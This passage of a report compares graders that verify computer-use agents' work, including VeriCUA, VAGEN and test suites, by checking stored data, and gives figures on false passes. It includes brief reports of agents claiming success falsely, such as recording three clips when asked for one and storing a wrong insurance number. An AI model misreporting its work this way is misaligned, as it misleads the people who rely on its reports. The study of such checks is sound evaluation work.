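The grader first explores which applications, folders and database tables exist. It then turns the user's instruction into a list of requirements and picks a check for each one, such as a database query, a file read or a new screenshot. The grader can use the agent's statement that it has finished to decide where to look, but it passes a requirement only if stored data confirms it. To reject a requirement, the grader needs two separate checks that contradict it. If no mandatory requirement has failed but the evidence leaves at least one unsettled, the grader abstains. It can use only a fixed set of read commands, so that it doesn't alter the work it is checking.

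In one run, the user asked for one video, and the agent recorded three clips and reported success. A VLM grader that was shown the final screenshot passed the run, but VeriCUA found all three clips in the phone's media store. Checking stored data can also correct false rejections. When an agent queued items for playback in the right order, the VLM grader rejected the run, but VeriCUA confirmed the order from the player's database.

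The next table compares the two graders, both using Gemini 3 Flash, on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), desktop tasks (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard). Each benchmark's own program supplied the reference labels. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | VLM grader passed | VeriCUA passed | VeriCUA abstained | VeriCUA's false positive rate without abstentions |
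|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | about 40 | 6 (15.4%) | 3 (7.7%) | about 9 | 9% |
| OSWorld | 201 | 56 (27.9%) | 28 (13.9%) | about 37 | 17% |
| ScienceBoard | 129 | 32 (24.8%) | 7 (5.4%) | about 37 | 8% |

The false positive rate halved on AndroidWorld and OSWorld, but the AndroidWorld difference was only three runs. The published rates also count abstentions as fails. This favours VeriCUA, because abstaining on a failed run counted as correctly rejecting it, and the VLM grader could not abstain.

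On OSWorld, VeriCUA gave a verdict on about 164 of the 201 failed runs and passed 28 of those, or 17%. If it had also had to give a verdict on the other 37 and had passed half of them, its false positive rate would have been about 23%. Its advantage over the VLM grader would have disappeared only if it had passed more than three-quarters of the 37. The abstentions therefore exaggerate the improvement but probably don't account for all of it.

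Abstaining also means that some successful runs don't pass. VeriCUA abstained on about 79 OSWorld runs, and about 42 of them had succeeded. With abstentions counted as fails, it rejected 29% of the successful runs, compared with 25% for the VLM grader. It marked only about four successful runs as definite fails. If a person judged the 79 abstentions correctly, about 32 errors would remain in 361 runs, compared with 96 for the VLM grader.

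Access to stored data wasn't enough by itself to reduce false passes. Sun and colleagues also had a model write one checking script for each task, with full access to the device. The scripts passed 16.9% of failed runs on AndroidWorld, 25.9% on OSWorld and 21.7% on ScienceBoard, about as many as the VLM grader. A script can query the wrong place if the model writes it without first exploring the application.

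To separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the rules, the researchers also ran VeriCUA on AndroidWorld without its file and database reads. It still passed only three failed runs, but it reached a verdict on just 45% of runs instead of 82%, and recall fell from 88% to 58%. In this small test, the rule against passing without evidence already kept false passes low. Adding the stored data didn't reduce them further, but it let the grader accept more of the successful runs.

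Some of the false passes may be correct. By the researchers' count, the OSWorld program had wrongly failed about 18 of the 28 runs counted as false passes for VeriCUA. The VLM grader's 56 false passes probably include some of these errors too, so removing them would change both figures.

### The same method on recordings

VeriCUA can also grade a recording, but then it can't query the machine. The published accuracy figures for the human-labelled OSReward runs let us calculate and compare how often VeriCUA and a single call to the same model wrongly pass or wrongly fail a run.

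| Runs | Grader | Failed runs passed | Successful runs rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,019 | Single call | 21% | 3% | 87.0% |
| All 1,019 | VeriCUA | 7% | 20% | 87.2% |
| 284 hard runs | Single call | 56% | 14% | 57.0% |
| 284 hard runs | VeriCUA | 26% | 37% | 70.4% |

On the full set, VeriCUA avoided about 78 false passes but added about 76 false fails, so it was stricter with almost the same accuracy. One would expect such a near-even trade when runs look alike. On the hard runs it gained 13 points of accuracy, but seven in ten of those runs had failed, which favors a stricter grader. But recordings do sometimes contain evidence that a grader has overlooked, and the Universal Verifier's method of choosing screenshots can help in those cases.

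### Starting with the cheapest evidence

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, also let a grader inspect the machine, but only when screenshots and a summary aren't enough. Their grader, VAGEN, first reads the final screenshot and a summary of what the agent did. If the outcome isn't clear, it chooses earlier screenshots to inspect. If the outcome is still unclear, it runs commands on the computer or operates the software itself. For instance, after an agent has bought a book, the grader can open the shop's order page.

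The results below compare VAGEN with a grader that received only the task and the final screenshot, on human-labeled OSWorld tasks. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The false positive rates are estimates calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Agent that did the tasks | Grader | Failed runs passed | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Final screenshot | about 23% | 27% |
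| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | VAGEN | about 12% | 5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Final screenshot | about 10% | 47% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | VAGEN | about 5% | 10% |

VAGEN halved false passes, as VeriCUA did on this benchmark. VAGEN also greatly reduced false fails. The two studies used different runs, models and labels, so their figures don't show which grader is better. Both studies compare a grader that investigates with one that sees very little.

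When Cui and colleagues removed all of the grader's tools for interacting with the machine, its accuracy on the Claude runs, this time measured against the benchmark's scripts, fell from 83.1% to 78.5%. Removing only the command-line tools lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, and removing only the ability to operate the screen lowered it by 3.7. A grader can therefore learn a lot by opening the right page, even without direct access to files or a database.

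VAGEN's summary of the run also keeps what the agent did and saw but leaves out its plans. This raised accuracy by 2.2 points for the weaker agent, UI-TARS, and by 0.3 for Claude. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to the weaker agent making more errors in its reasoning.

The order of the stages saves effort but risks a false pass. VAGEN may stop as soon as it finds clear evidence, and version B of the note form appears to provide it by showing the word "Saved" and the note in the list. A grader that stopped there would miss the empty database. VeriCUA's rule is safer in this case because it requires evidence from stored data that the note persists, however convincing the screen looks.

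### Testing the check itself

Someone who writes a check for a single feature can test it on cases with known answers. *Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for the programs that judge agents in simulated phone apps. Among other tests, each program must give no credit when the agent has done nothing, fail runs that have the wrong value or end before the required change, and pass runs that reach the right result by a different route. The verdict depends only on the stored state, not on screenshots.

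*ComponentBench* adds near misses, which are states that are close to the right one but must still fail. One of its pages has three similar tables, Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent must filter Invoices to show late payments in euros, then press that table's Apply button. Filtering the wrong table fails, and so does choosing the right filters without pressing Apply. Agents often make such errors. In an automatic classification of 8,864 failed runs, 11.6% lacked the final confirmation, and another 11.2% involved the wrong target.

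These cases translate directly to the note form. A check for it should give the following verdicts:

| Test case | Right verdict | Faulty check that the case exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody types or saves anything | Fail | One that finds a note left over from an earlier test |
| The tester types the note but doesn't save it | Fail | One that reads the text box |
| Version B shows "Saved" and stores nothing | Fail | One that trusts the message |
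| Version C stores the text in the title column | Fail | One that only counts rows |
| The form overwrites yesterday's note with the new text | Fail | One that only searches for the new text |
| The form saves the new note and deletes yesterday's | Fail | One that ignores other records |
| One click stores the note twice | Fail | One that accepts "at least one" new row |
| A working form has its button in a different place | Pass | One that clicks at fixed coordinates |
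| Version A works as requested | Pass | One that demands something nobody asked for |

The last two rows matter as much as the others because a check that rejects everything would get the first seven right. The broken versions are easy to make: a developer can disable or alter the save function, much as the no-op ablation disabled parts of the table library.

A criterion that gives all nine verdicts could read as follows:

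> Start with a database that contains one note, "Call the dentist". Open the form in a browser, enter "Return the library book" and save it once. The page must show "Saved". Restart the server and open the page in a new browser session. The new note must appear in the list. The database must contain exactly one new row, with "Return the library book" in the body column and nothing in the title column. The earlier note must be unchanged. If the tester can't read the database, the result is "not established", which doesn't count as a pass.

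The browser steps also catch the overlay that covers the button, and the restart catches a server that keeps its notes only in memory. The exact comparison of values follows *LegacyWorld*, where an agent added a patient to a dental practice's records and reported success. The record looked plausible, but the insurance number in the database was 4212505 instead of the 1234567890 specified in the task.

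A check of the final state can still miss a fault in the steps that lead to it. Wang and colleagues describe a payment setting in the Chinese app Meituan, where the first tap on "Disable quick pay" opens a confirmation without changing the setting. A simulated copy of the app turned the setting off on the first tap and still passed a check of the final value. If a user wants the note form to require confirmation before it overwrites a note, the criterion has to include that confirmation as a separate step.

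The person or model that writes the check should also work from the request, not from the finished code. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of validating their simulated apps. When they compared the apps independently against recordings of the real app, 91.1% of 200 workflows matched the original in every respect tested. When they based the validation on the same interpretation used to build the app, 79.1% did. Agents trained in the independently validated apps kept 94.0% of their improvement on real phones, compared with 54.7% for the others. The experiment didn't study acceptance checks, but the same problem can arise when a coding agent misunderstands a request and then tests its work against that misunderstanding.

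### Cost, access and rejected work

These experiments differ widely in how much good work a change rejects for each false pass it avoids. The table gives approximate counts, with VeriCUA's abstentions counted as fails.

| Change | Runs | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebJudge to the Universal Verifier, both with GPT-5.2 | 106 recorded runs | 16 fewer | Almost unchanged |
| Single call to VeriCUA, same model | 1,019 recorded runs | 78 fewer | 76 more |
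| Final screenshot to VeriCUA, same model | 361 runs with machine access | 28 fewer | 6 more |
| Final screenshot to VAGEN, same model | 361 runs with machine access | 14 fewer | 53 fewer |

The trade-off in the second change is worthwhile only if a false pass does more harm than a false fail. That is plausible for a patient's record, where somebody may act on the wrong number, but less clear for a draft web page that the user can inspect and correct. In training, false fails can discard scarce examples of success, so the better balance of errors can help. When Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS with VAGEN's verdicts as the reward, its success rate on OSWorld rose from 22.4% to 34.3%. It reached 30.5% with the strongest of the other graders they tried.

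Investigating also takes more computation. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and 97 seconds per run, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for the generated script. On recordings from OSReward, it used about 350,000 tokens per run, roughly ten times as many as three simpler graders combined. That much extra computation is hard to justify on the full set of recordings, where accuracy barely changed. VAGEN limits its computation by stopping early, and on average it looked at fewer screenshots than a grader that received the last 15 automatically.

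The checks a grader can run often depend on its access. The developer of a new application can usually read its database, restart its server and restore its data after each test, so the note-form criterion needs no special permission. The AndroidWorld tests gave VeriCUA full control of an emulated phone and a saved copy of its state. A user whose agent has booked a flight can't access the airline's database, but if the user lets the grader log in, it can open the booking page in a new session and compare the passenger, date and price with the request. If the grader can't do that either, it can abstain, which gives a person the chance to check the booking before relying on it.
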